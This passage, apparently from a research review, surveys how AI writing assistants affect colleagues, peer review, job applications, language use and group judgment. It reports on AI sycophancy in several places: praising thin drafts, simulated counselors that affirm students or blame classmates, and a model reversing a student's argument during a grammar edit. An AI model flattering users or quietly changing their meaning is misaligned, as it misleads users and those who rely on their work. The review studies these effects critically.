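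Vaccari's model also includes evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. For the honest employee, the equivalent might be a half-hour conversation with the director about the plan. If she has thought about who calls in the evening, her answers will show it, whoever wrote the memo. But these conversations take time, and with assistants the director has 75 strong memos a year to ask about instead of 50.

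## Colleagues, authors and applicants who receive AI-assisted work

Marta's director has to check memos that an AI assistant wrote in seconds, so he now does some of the work it saved her. Researchers have looked for similar burdens among office workers, scientific authors and job applicants. Nearly all of their evidence concerns AI assistance in general, though it's an open question whether sycophancy plays a part in peer review.

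### Workslop

In September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching and training to employers, worked with Stanford University's Social Media Lab to survey 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop". The term means AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't advance the task. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received some in the past month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. About half of recipients considered the senders less creative, capable or reliable, and 42% trusted them less, according to The Decoder.

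BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop. The annual total would be $8.9 million for those 4,000 people, but $22 million for all 10,000.

The survey has bigger problems. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced the work, so some of the bad work they attributed to AI may have been done without it. The results also don't show how much time people spent fixing colleagues' work before AI, so we can't tell how much of the two hours is new. BetterUp has an interest in a large number, since the page that presents the results also advertises its platform.

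*Workslop*, a later survey of 962 US desk workers, got similar results, with 38% reporting that they had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. The survey used nearly the same definition and also relied on recipients' guesses, so the agreement doesn't show that the guesses were right. Respondents were also asked about their own work, and 52.7% said they had sent some workslop themselves. This is more useful evidence because senders know whether they used AI and have little reason to admit to bad work they didn't do.

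In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 workers (18.9% of respondents) described AI moving work onto the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut padding or redo the task. One complained of drafts where "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Labeling the text as AI-generated doesn't necessarily help. Another respondent hated getting AI content with a request to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

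Many workers don't disclose that they used AI, so their colleagues have to guess. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off AI material as their own.

None of these surveys varied how flattering the assistant was. Flattery could make workslop more common, because a user whose assistant calls a thin draft excellent has less reason to reread it. People who trusted AI more did send more workslop, but they might check their work less even without the assistant's praise.

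Colleagues may also hear from AI users less often. Half of the workers in the Melbourne survey said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), participants read scenarios about doing work tasks with or without AI and rated how likely they would be to ask colleagues for help. AI use lowered these ratings, but using the AI in a space visible to colleagues protected against the drop. The study measured only intentions and did not examine the effects on colleagues.

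### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

Peer review offers better evidence than these surveys because some conferences publish their scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, posts its reviews online, even for papers it rejects. Three or more researchers usually review each paper. In 2024, they scored papers from 1 to 10, where 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

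*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro et al., 2024) estimates that 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. The researchers ran the reviews through GPTZero, a program that detects AI text, and subtracted its error rate, the 1.7% of pre-ChatGPT reviews that it wrongly flagged. The true share was probably higher, because they didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

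AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Even a small difference in review scores can matter near the acceptance threshold. Latona and colleagues matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review to similar papers with only human reviews. Each pair had to share all their other scores, so a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted score could only match a paper with human scores of 5, 6 and a third number. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, over a baseline acceptance rate of 73.6%.

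Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users got better papers, but not differences between reviewers. Inexperienced reviewers, for example, might be both gentler and more likely to use AI, in which case they would have given higher scores even without it. The detector also couldn't show whether a reviewer had asked AI for a verdict or only for better grammar.

### The 2026 comparison

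Two years later, AI was writing whole reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) counted 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026. Pangram sells AI-detection software, but outside researchers have tested it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that the software labeled no purely human reviews as AI, but did mislabel 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished.

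That error alone would barely change the 21%. Pangram found some AI involvement in roughly another 39% of reviews, and even if AI had merely polished every one of them, the error would have added only about one percentage point. Reviews where a person supplied the main points and AI expanded them could have added more.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 papers that had received one of each. The paper's summary puts the AI-generated scores "a full point higher" on average, but the detailed results give averages of 4.43 for AI and 4.13 for humans, a difference of 0.3 points, which is the figure to use. The full point may come from a different comparison in Pangram's data. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), AI-generated reviews scored fully human-written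 papers a whole point above fully AI-generated papers.

The reviews also differed in what they discussed. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to praise it. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would scale up.

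AI-generated reviews may give authors less credit than human reviews do for making a paper readable, and more for documenting every setting. It isn't obvious which priorities are better. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers tended to give lower scores to papers that focus on limitations, which is a worse sign for careful authors.

### Whether leniency toward an author is sycophancy

Emi suggests that sycophancy could explain the higher scores. But the assistant's user is the reviewer, not the author, so a sycophantic assistant would help reviewers who liked the paper to praise it and those who disliked it to reject it. This would push scores apart, with no obvious reason for the average to rise.

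Sycophancy could still raise scores if the model treats the reviewer as the paper's author. This might happen because authors often ask assistants for feedback on their own drafts. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same paper several times, with the user claiming to be its author, a neutral reviewer or a reviewer who wants to reject it.

The evidence points more toward poor judgment than toward flattery. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. For ICLR, they used one human review of each paper to measure its quality and compared the remaining reviews. AI-assisted reviews gave papers with a quality score of 3 or less about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but the difference was close to zero for good papers.

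They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews by itself, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. On ICLR 2026 papers, the gap between GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected papers was only about half as large as the gap between human reviewers' scores, and the Llama and Qwen models tested showed almost no gap. Giving every paper a similar score helps weak authors, even when the reviewer isn't favoring anyone in particular.

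The models' higher scores also don't seem to depend on the reviewer's verdict. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) compared AI and human reviews that made the same overall recommendation on the same paper, and all three models still gave higher scores than the humans.

GPT-4o became harsh when its task changed. Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, as an area chair would, which to accept. It recommended accepting 19% of them, while the real area chairs had accepted 47%. Sycophancy toward authors should have made it generous in both roles.

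Human reviewers seem to remove much of the models' leniency. GPT-4o alone scored human-written ICLR 2025 papers 1.6 points higher than people did, but the scores in AI-assisted reviews that people submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were only about a quarter of a point higher. Reviewers may have lowered the model's scores, or chosen the scores themselves and used AI only for the wording. The leniency is therefore best treated as an effect of AI assistance. Sycophancy may contribute to it, but nobody has isolated its effect.

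### Who loses when some scores rise

Only some papers get a kinder reviewer, and because places are limited, those papers can take places from others. If every review score rose by 0.3 points, the conference could raise its cutoff and accept the same papers.

Suppose 1,000 papers compete for 300 places. Half have an AI-assisted review, and their acceptance rate is 3.1 percentage points higher than the other half's, as in Latona and colleagues' overall result. The conference then accepts about 158 papers from the first half and 142 from the second, instead of 150 from each, so about eight papers gain a place and eight lose one. The authors who lose out may never have used AI, and their reviewers didn't use it either. They also can't find out that this is why they lost, because the decisive reviews were of other people's papers.

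In practice, the number of places is somewhat flexible. ICLR's acceptance rate ranged from 24% to 36% between 2018 and 2024, so area chairs may have made room for some of the extra papers by accepting more. To the extent they did, fewer authors lost a place, but an acceptance meant a little less.

More papers are also landing near the acceptance cutoff, so small differences matter more. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that by 2025 six in ten first-round ratings were a 5 or a 6. They also simulated the 2027 conference, with a coarser rating scale and about three reviews per paper, and found that 21% of papers landed exactly on the cutoff. In the same simulations, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a one in four chance of rejection, up from one in eight in 2023.

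Arbuzov and colleagues did not test whether AI use caused any of this, but they did study another way scores rise unevenly. After authors reply to their reviews, reviewers often raise low scores and rarely lower high ones. The researchers simulated these increases, assuming the replies contained no new information. About a third of the papers that the increases added to the accepted list belonged there, meaning they were in the top 32% by quality, compared with half of the papers they displaced. Leniency that mostly helps weak papers would probably do similar damage.

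Punishing AI use can also hurt people who did not use it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lets some reviewers use AI and has others agree not to. In 2026, it caught 506 reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). Many were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the organizers rejected 497 of those papers. Most machine-learning papers have several authors, so some people probably lost a publication because of a co-author's review that they had never seen.

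### Applicants who write their own cover letters

Employers have long used cover letters partly to test effort, since an applicant who studies the job and writes about it is probably interested and able. Theoretical models in which writing takes little effort predict that AI will weaken this test, and two studies of online job platforms suggest that it has.

*Making Talk Cheap* measured how closely freelancers on Freelancer.com tailored their applications to coding jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26. This was a large advantage, since most jobs in the sample drew bids between $30 and $250.

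Before AI tools spread, employers had good reason to pay extra for workers who sent tailored applications, because tailoring took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. Afterward, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish, and employers became much less willing to pay for it. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

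The freelancer with the careful letter has lost most of her $26 advantage, though she has done nothing differently. She could lower her price, but more able workers tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose mainly on price. In the study's simulation of a market where letters reveal nothing, employers hired the least able fifth of workers 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that an AI tool made cover letters less informative, but it found no change in wages or in the overall number of interviews, hires or completed jobs. These totals could stay the same even if the jobs went to different people, for example if employers hired weaker writers who used AI instead of stronger writers who didn't.

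The study also suggests that effort still helps. Most people sent the AI's letter with few or no changes, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing. A one-standard-deviation increase in editing time was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point rise in the offer rate, which averaged about 0.44%. This may be partly because people take more care over jobs that suit them. The study also made this comparison only among AI-assisted letters, so it doesn't show how letters written without AI would fare.

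An applicant may have to wait for employers to find a better test than the cover letter. In the simulation from *Making Talk Cheap*, workers as a group were 4% worse off when letters were no longer informative, even after counting the time they saved on writing. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able people. They would therefore have little financial reason to replace the cover letter.

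## Uniform prose and its spread into other people's language

Employers learn less from a well-tailored cover letter once every applicant can send one. Other kinds of writing may lose information in the same way if millions of people draft with the same few assistants. Homogenization is researchers' term for a fall in variety across people. It could affect people who never use an assistant because the texts they read may grow more alike, and they may pick up the style themselves.

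### Measuring how alike texts are

Researchers often measure variety with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers. These numbers work like coordinates, so every text becomes a point, and texts with similar meanings land close together. The variety of a collection is then the average distance between its points:

D = [2 ÷ (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of texts, d(i, j) is the distance between texts i and j, and the sum counts each pair once.

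Suppose three essays sit on a line at positions 0, 2 and 6. The distances between them are 2, 4 and 6, so the average distance, D, is 4. An assistant that moves each essay halfway toward position 10 leaves them at 5, 6 and 8, and D falls to 2. An assistant that adds 10 to every position leaves them at 10, 12 and 16, and D is still 4. The second assistant changes the essays more but doesn't make them more alike.

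*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a measure of this kind to 427 stories. Each story passed along a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised it. Raters found the stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were more similar to one another in meaning, which someone who reads only one story wouldn't notice.

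Whether texts seem more alike can depend on what is measured. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without seeing an AI suggestion. Seeing the suggestion made their wording and grammatical structure more like the AI's, but the rise in similarity of meaning was small enough to be due to chance.

Evidence from published writing is mixed too. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They concluded that the prose had not homogenized, mainly because vocabulary became more varied. But their measure covers variety within each paper, and a thousand papers can all use the same wide vocabulary. They also tested homogenization more directly by measuring the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41%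 through the 2010s, rose to 0.45% in 2025 and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small and started in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it's weak evidence for either side.

### Essays that took no side

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and had the other 45 write alone. Twenty-eight of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model write any of it. The other 27 relied heavily on the model.

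Heavy users wrote essays that took neither side 68.9% more often than people without AI did. For example, if 10 of every 30 essays written without AI were neutral, about 17 of every 30 by heavy users would be. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice but were just as satisfied with them, which Abdulhai and colleagues call a paradox.

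The number of neutral essays is less certain than it looks. GPT-4o, rather than a person, judged which side each essay took. More importantly, participants were randomly given access to the model, but they chose how much to rely on it. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would have avoided this problem, but the headline result covers only the heavy users.

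A second experiment used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students had made fairly small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction.

Even when asked to revise for grammar, a model could change what an essay argued. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

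Most grammar edits were much milder than this example. On one embedding scale, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved essays by only 0.04 to 0.05 when given the grammar instruction without the expert's comments. The instruction for "minimal" edits moved them by 0.24 to 0.35, but it was worded "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows much more than minimal edits. On another scale, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the effect of the grammar instruction. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that followed them did more than correct grammar. A writer who asks only for corrections will usually keep most of their meaning, but the conclusion is still worth checking.

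### Why AI can make writing both neutral and extreme

These neutral essays seem to contradict the finding that AI assistance makes political writers look more extreme. One likely reason is that the models received different input. In the political experiment, Röttger and colleagues always gave the model some form of the writer's own position. Someone who enters only a question about money and happiness gives the model no position to argue for, so it may well describe both sides. If the writer enters three reasons for compulsory vaccination, the model will argue for compulsory vaccination. Röttger and colleagues found the largest rise in extremity when the model had only a list of the writer's reasons, which fits this explanation.

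The topics and measures also differ. "It depends" is a more natural answer to whether money brings happiness than to whether vaccination should be compulsory. GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral, while human readers rated the political paragraphs on a scale. Both results could also occur in the same group. If AI made some mild supporters neutral and others firm, the group would write more neutral texts, and its remaining texts would be more extreme.

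Researchers could test this by having people write about the same question with a model and varying only whether the model is given their opinion. Either way, readers can be misled, because a neutral essay may hide the writer's opinion and a forceful paragraph may exaggerate it.

### From AI text into speech

People who use different assistants can end up with the same phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in a collection of AI text and not once in a comparable human collection. The phrase was rare in base models, which have only learned to continue text, but common in models that several companies had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers suspect that companies train on text from one another's models.

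*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The AI-associated words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. But journalists may have pasted some of those words from AI output, so the figures don't show that anyone's own vocabulary changed.

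Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers can't paste AI text into a conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They tracked 20 AI-associated words, such as "delve", alongside 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine".

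Use of the AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average. Use of the synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance. Fourteen of the 20 words rose and six fell, including "realm", supposedly a typical AI word. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 30 uses to 50, too few to rule out chance. "Align" had one of the clearest increases, but people may have used it more because they were discussing aligning AI with human values.

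The mix of speakers also shifted. Each podcast contributed the same number of episodes before and after, but episode lengths changed, and Lex Fridman's podcast went from about 21% of the words to 31%. Some of the difference could therefore reflect how he and his guests talk.

Even in a perfectly balanced collection, a rise in AI-associated words after ChatGPT's release would not by itself show that AI caused it. Many of these words were already becoming more common and might have kept spreading without AI, as "touch base" once did. The models may have learned words that were coming into fashion and then sped up their spread. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how people would have talked without ChatGPT.

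Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to estimate ChatGPT's effect on the words people use in speech. The study now covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, up to April 2026. They compared each word with a group of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor, weighted so that the group's combined use followed the same trend as the word's before ChatGPT's release. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

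In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above its stand-in between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common and eight less common. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates, they found no such rise. An ordinary trend is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but some other change that began around the same time could have favored the same words, such as podcasts inviting more guests who already talked that way.

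An experiment with 496 people shows how a chatbot's words could get into people's speech. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

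People copy words from each other about as much as they do from an AI. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI* (2026), language learners talked with an AI and with a person. The AI used more than twice as many words that were new to the conversation as the person did. After accounting for this and for how much the learners spoke, the researchers found no reliable overall difference in how many words the learners picked up. An assistant's influence on vocabulary may come mainly from how much it talks and how many people it talks to.

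But everyone in the picture game had just used a chatbot, and the podcast researchers didn't know which speakers used AI. A guest who says "delve" without a script may be a ChatGPT user. A listener who has never used ChatGPT could learn the word from that guest, but podcast recordings can't show whether that happens. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one central source influenced people who had no direct contact with it. The simulation assumes that people copy their neighbors, so it shows only how such a spread could work.

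### Copying a word and then avoiding it

Han (2026) suggests in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that people who often see a word because models favor it may start using it themselves. If the word becomes common enough to attract notice, people may recognize it as "AI-like" and avoid it. Other words may become ordinary without attracting notice, and some may never catch on.

"Delve" fits this account well. The table shows how often it came up in podcasts compared with its stand-in.

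| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Latest months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Mixed topics | +9% | −35% |

Han points out that models changed at about the same time. OpenAI's newer models use "delve" much less, so people may have stopped using it simply because they no longer saw it. That could explain a return to the old level, but use of the word fell below it. People may have copied the newer models by using the word less, but Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT disfavors. At least part of the drop is therefore more likely due to people deliberately avoiding the word.

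Speakers on the mixed-topic podcasts had hardly taken up "delve" before they largely gave it up, though the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 7% to 57% below the stand-in. People can learn that "delve" sounds like an AI assistant without using one, so the word's bad reputation may have reached more people than the habit of using it did.

Academic writing shows similar reversals. In the CHI papers, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate" and "showcase" followed the same path. "Underscore" kept climbing, from 0.12 to 1.23, although it became less common in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied. This contrast suggests that assistants add the word to papers by people who don't use it in speech. Kosch and colleagues found that only six of 17 supposed AI words were still at least twice as common in 2026 as before ChatGPT,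 so readers who rely on older lists of these words will miss much of the more recent AI text.

Readers may also suspect the wrong people of using AI. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes how online commentators linked ChatGPT's use of "delve" to Nigerian English. The paper doesn't accept that the word belongs to one country. But if readers treat it as a sign of AI, Nigerians who have always used it may have to stop or risk looking as if AI wrote for them.

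### Uniform style is not flattery

A common prose style differs from sycophancy because it doesn't depend on the position being argued. An assistant can use the phrase "a testament to the" both in a memo arguing for closing Marta's evening shift and in one arguing for keeping it.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance gave writers a "narrower, more agreeable register". They came across as friendlier, more optimistic, more hopeful (by 9.1 points out of 100) and less disgusted (by 3.5 points). When Abdulhai and colleagues had models make general revisions to student essays, the essays became more emotional overall, with a larger increase in positive words than in negative ones. Positive words became 37% to 54% more common, and negative words 24% to 38% more common.

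This tone can mislead a recipient even if the assistant hasn't flattered anyone. Suppose a helpline worker is furious about the planned closure and asks an assistant to polish her email to the director. The assistant may keep all her objections but make her sound calm and hopeful. The director may then think the worker can accept the closure.

Flattery and an upbeat style may also share a cause. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models learned their confident, cheerful style because human raters prefer it. Ratings seem to explain only part of sycophancy, though, and the same may be true of tone. Researchers could test for a shared cause by making a model less sycophantic and measuring whether its users' texts become less cheerful or less alike.

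### Weaker writers and lost variety

Losing some of this variety does little harm. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weakest. It also roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. For an immigrant writing to a landlord or an employer, this can remove a disadvantage unrelated to the request, and the recipient gets a clearer letter.

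An immigrant who writes without AI may be worse off, however. Her mistakes didn't stand out when most letters contained a few, but they do among polished ones.

Polished writing isn't always easier to read. The CHI papers' score on a standard readability scale, where lower means harder, fell from 28.3 in 2023 to 18.6 in 2026. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences. The decline also began before ChatGPT, so AI is at most part of the cause. But if assistants do encourage denser prose, the help they give less fluent writers makes papers harder for less fluent readers.

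Losing opinions, doubts and personal experience is more serious, but a writer can get help with English without giving those up. In Abdulhai and colleagues' user study, people who used AI lightly wrote essays much like those of people who didn't use it. Grammar corrections alone also usually changed little. In Li and colleagues' story experiment, stories planned by a person and written by AI regained some of the variety missing from all-AI stories and were just as creative. However, everyone in Abdulhai and colleagues' user study was a native English speaker. Someone who struggles to write in English may need the assistant to do more than fix the grammar, which gives it more chances to change what they meant.

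## Whether AI influence spreads through groups to people who do not use it

When ten people consult the same assistant, their memos can all contain the same mistake. This is worse for a reader than ten memos that are written in a similar style but recommend different things. Sycophancy has almost the opposite effect, because a sycophantic assistant supports whatever each person already thinks. Both effects could reach a colleague who never uses AI, but in different ways.

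### Shared errors and private validation

Suppose Marta's director, who does not use an AI assistant, asks ten department heads how busy the helpline is in the evening. All ten ask an assistant, and it gives them the same outdated figure. The director will probably treat their agreement as confirmation, though all ten answers came from the same source. Researchers call such mistakes correlated errors, meaning that several people are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. These errors can occur even when the assistant does not flatter anyone.

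If the assistant instead supports each head's own guess, each head becomes surer, like the players in the triples game, though the group's average may not change. The director then has to choose between people who are harder to persuade.

Someone who didn't consult an AI assistant could lose influence in such a group. In a hypothetical case, the director weights each opinion by how sure its owner sounds, and all ten heads start at 50 out of 100, so each has a tenth of the say. If nine of them consult a flattering assistant and rise to 70, the tenth head's share falls to 50 ÷ (9 × 70 + 50), or about 7%, though she knows as much as before. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) offers the hypothesis that private sessions with AI could affect how well a team's members agree.

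In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after chatting with an ordinary AI assistant, but they also became more certain.

### How many opinions ten advisers are worth

Averaging several judgments helps because their errors partly cancel, with one person guessing too high and another too low. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error, a measure of how widely it spreads. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of an average of n judgments adds up n individual terms and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of people, then divides by n²:

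[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Asking more people shrinks the second part toward zero, but ρσ² remains however many people the director asks. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.2 are about as informative as 3.6 independent advisers. If their errors correlate at 0.77, they are only about as informative as 1.3 independent advisers, and increasing their number to a thousand would barely help.

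People seldom copy an assistant outright, so the weight they give it matters. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the ten heads' own errors correlate at 0.2, that all ten consult the same assistant, and that the assistant's errors are as large as a person's and unrelated to the heads' own. One person's error without AI has a variance of 1.

| Weight each head gives the assistant | Correlation between heads | Effective number of opinions | Variance of the group's average |
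|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| One fifth | 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

When the advisers rely on the assistant lightly, their opinions become more alike, but the average still improves because the assistant acts as an eleventh adviser. When they give it half the weight, the group does slightly worse than it would without AI. A more accurate assistant would deserve more weight. The director sees only that ten people agree, so he can't tell which row of the table applies.

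A perfectly sycophantic assistant would leave the heads' estimates as they are in the first row. It would make the heads more confident, but it would add no shared error because it would add no information.

### Shared errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI models correlate. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent opinions, slightly less than the 1.3 Spiro gives.

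The 0.77 correlation between errors partly reflects chance in the outcomes, which would affect any forecasters. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two excellent forecasters each give ten events a 30% chance and three of the events happen, their errors match perfectly even though neither made a mistake. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human crowds. A fairer comparison would measure individual people's errors on the same 568 questions in the same way.

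The 0.77 correlation is also between models, not people. It would describe ten advisers only if each adopted a different model's forecast unchanged. If they all copied the same model, the correlation would be close to 1, and if they gave that model's forecast only some weight, the correlation could be much lower.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had reached human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before the release with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The community had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it had also moved toward what happened, as well-informed people would without AI. After he accounted for that, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the community was associated with a further shift of only 0.23 points toward the models'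 forecasts, which could be chance.

This doesn't show that people were unaffected, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with a shift of up to 0.73 points. A bigger problem is that at the start of February 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and the three models whose forecasts Spiro used did not exist yet, so nobody could have copied them.

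Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find copying. Its community was far more accurate than any of the three models, and its published forecast is a kind of median, which a few copiers would barely move. The results might be very different in an office where the assistant gives more accurate answers than the staff would.

Another of Spiro's results suggests how flattery and shared errors could reinforce each other. Before ChatGPT, the community already overestimated events in roughly the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five subject areas, but it's plausible that models learned common human biases from human text. If ten people in an office all make the same mistake, an assistant that agrees with each of them makes them more confident in it, and their director then hears the same mistake from ten confident people.

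### Simulated classrooms and discussions

Following a whole group for weeks is expensive, so two research teams simulated groups instead. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulated a class of 20 students for 50 days. Each student is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. Fixed rules determine how often students chat and quarrel.

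A simulated student under enough stress consults an AI counselor with a probability equal to their dependence on it. Otherwise, the student either confides in a classmate or keeps the worry private. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the counselor's reply in one of six styles. In a second request, the same model updates the numbers that describe the student, based on the exchange.

Tamai and Dan ran ten such classrooms with each style and ten without AI. The table shows the average difference from the classrooms without AI for three of the styles.

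| Counselor's style | Stress | Self-reliance | Dependence on AI | Students who stopped attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming, tells students they are not at fault | −0.12 | −0.48 | +0.51 | +3.8 |
| Inciting, blames the people around them | +0.23 | −0.53 | +0.54 | +12.7 |
| Solution-oriented | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

The affirming and inciting counselors are both sycophantic, since they take the student's side whatever happened. But much of the damage comes from the simulation's rules. Every alternative to consulting the AI raises a student's self-reliance, even keeping a worry private. A student whose dependence reaches 0.40 also starts sending the counselor a fixed message about how nobody in class understands them. In one affirming classroom, this message accounted for 34 of the 51 consultations.

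Some results changed when Tamai and Dan altered the model's settings. The program had labeled the fixed message as a "dependence" type when passing it on for scoring. With a neutral label, no student in the affirming classroom stopped attending. When the researchers reduced the effect of each AI consultation to 30% of its original size, the affirming classroom became more stressed than the one without AI. A chat with the counselor then relieved less stress than the chat with a friend it replaced.

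The simulation provides little evidence about students who don't use the AI. In the classroom that Tamai and Dan examined most closely, students with the affirming counselor confided in classmates about half as often as students without AI. But the rules give students no benefit from being confided in, so they lose nothing when classmates confide in them less. Even the inciting counselor hardly changed the rate of quarrels, which was 5.6 per 100 student-days with it and 5.3 without AI.

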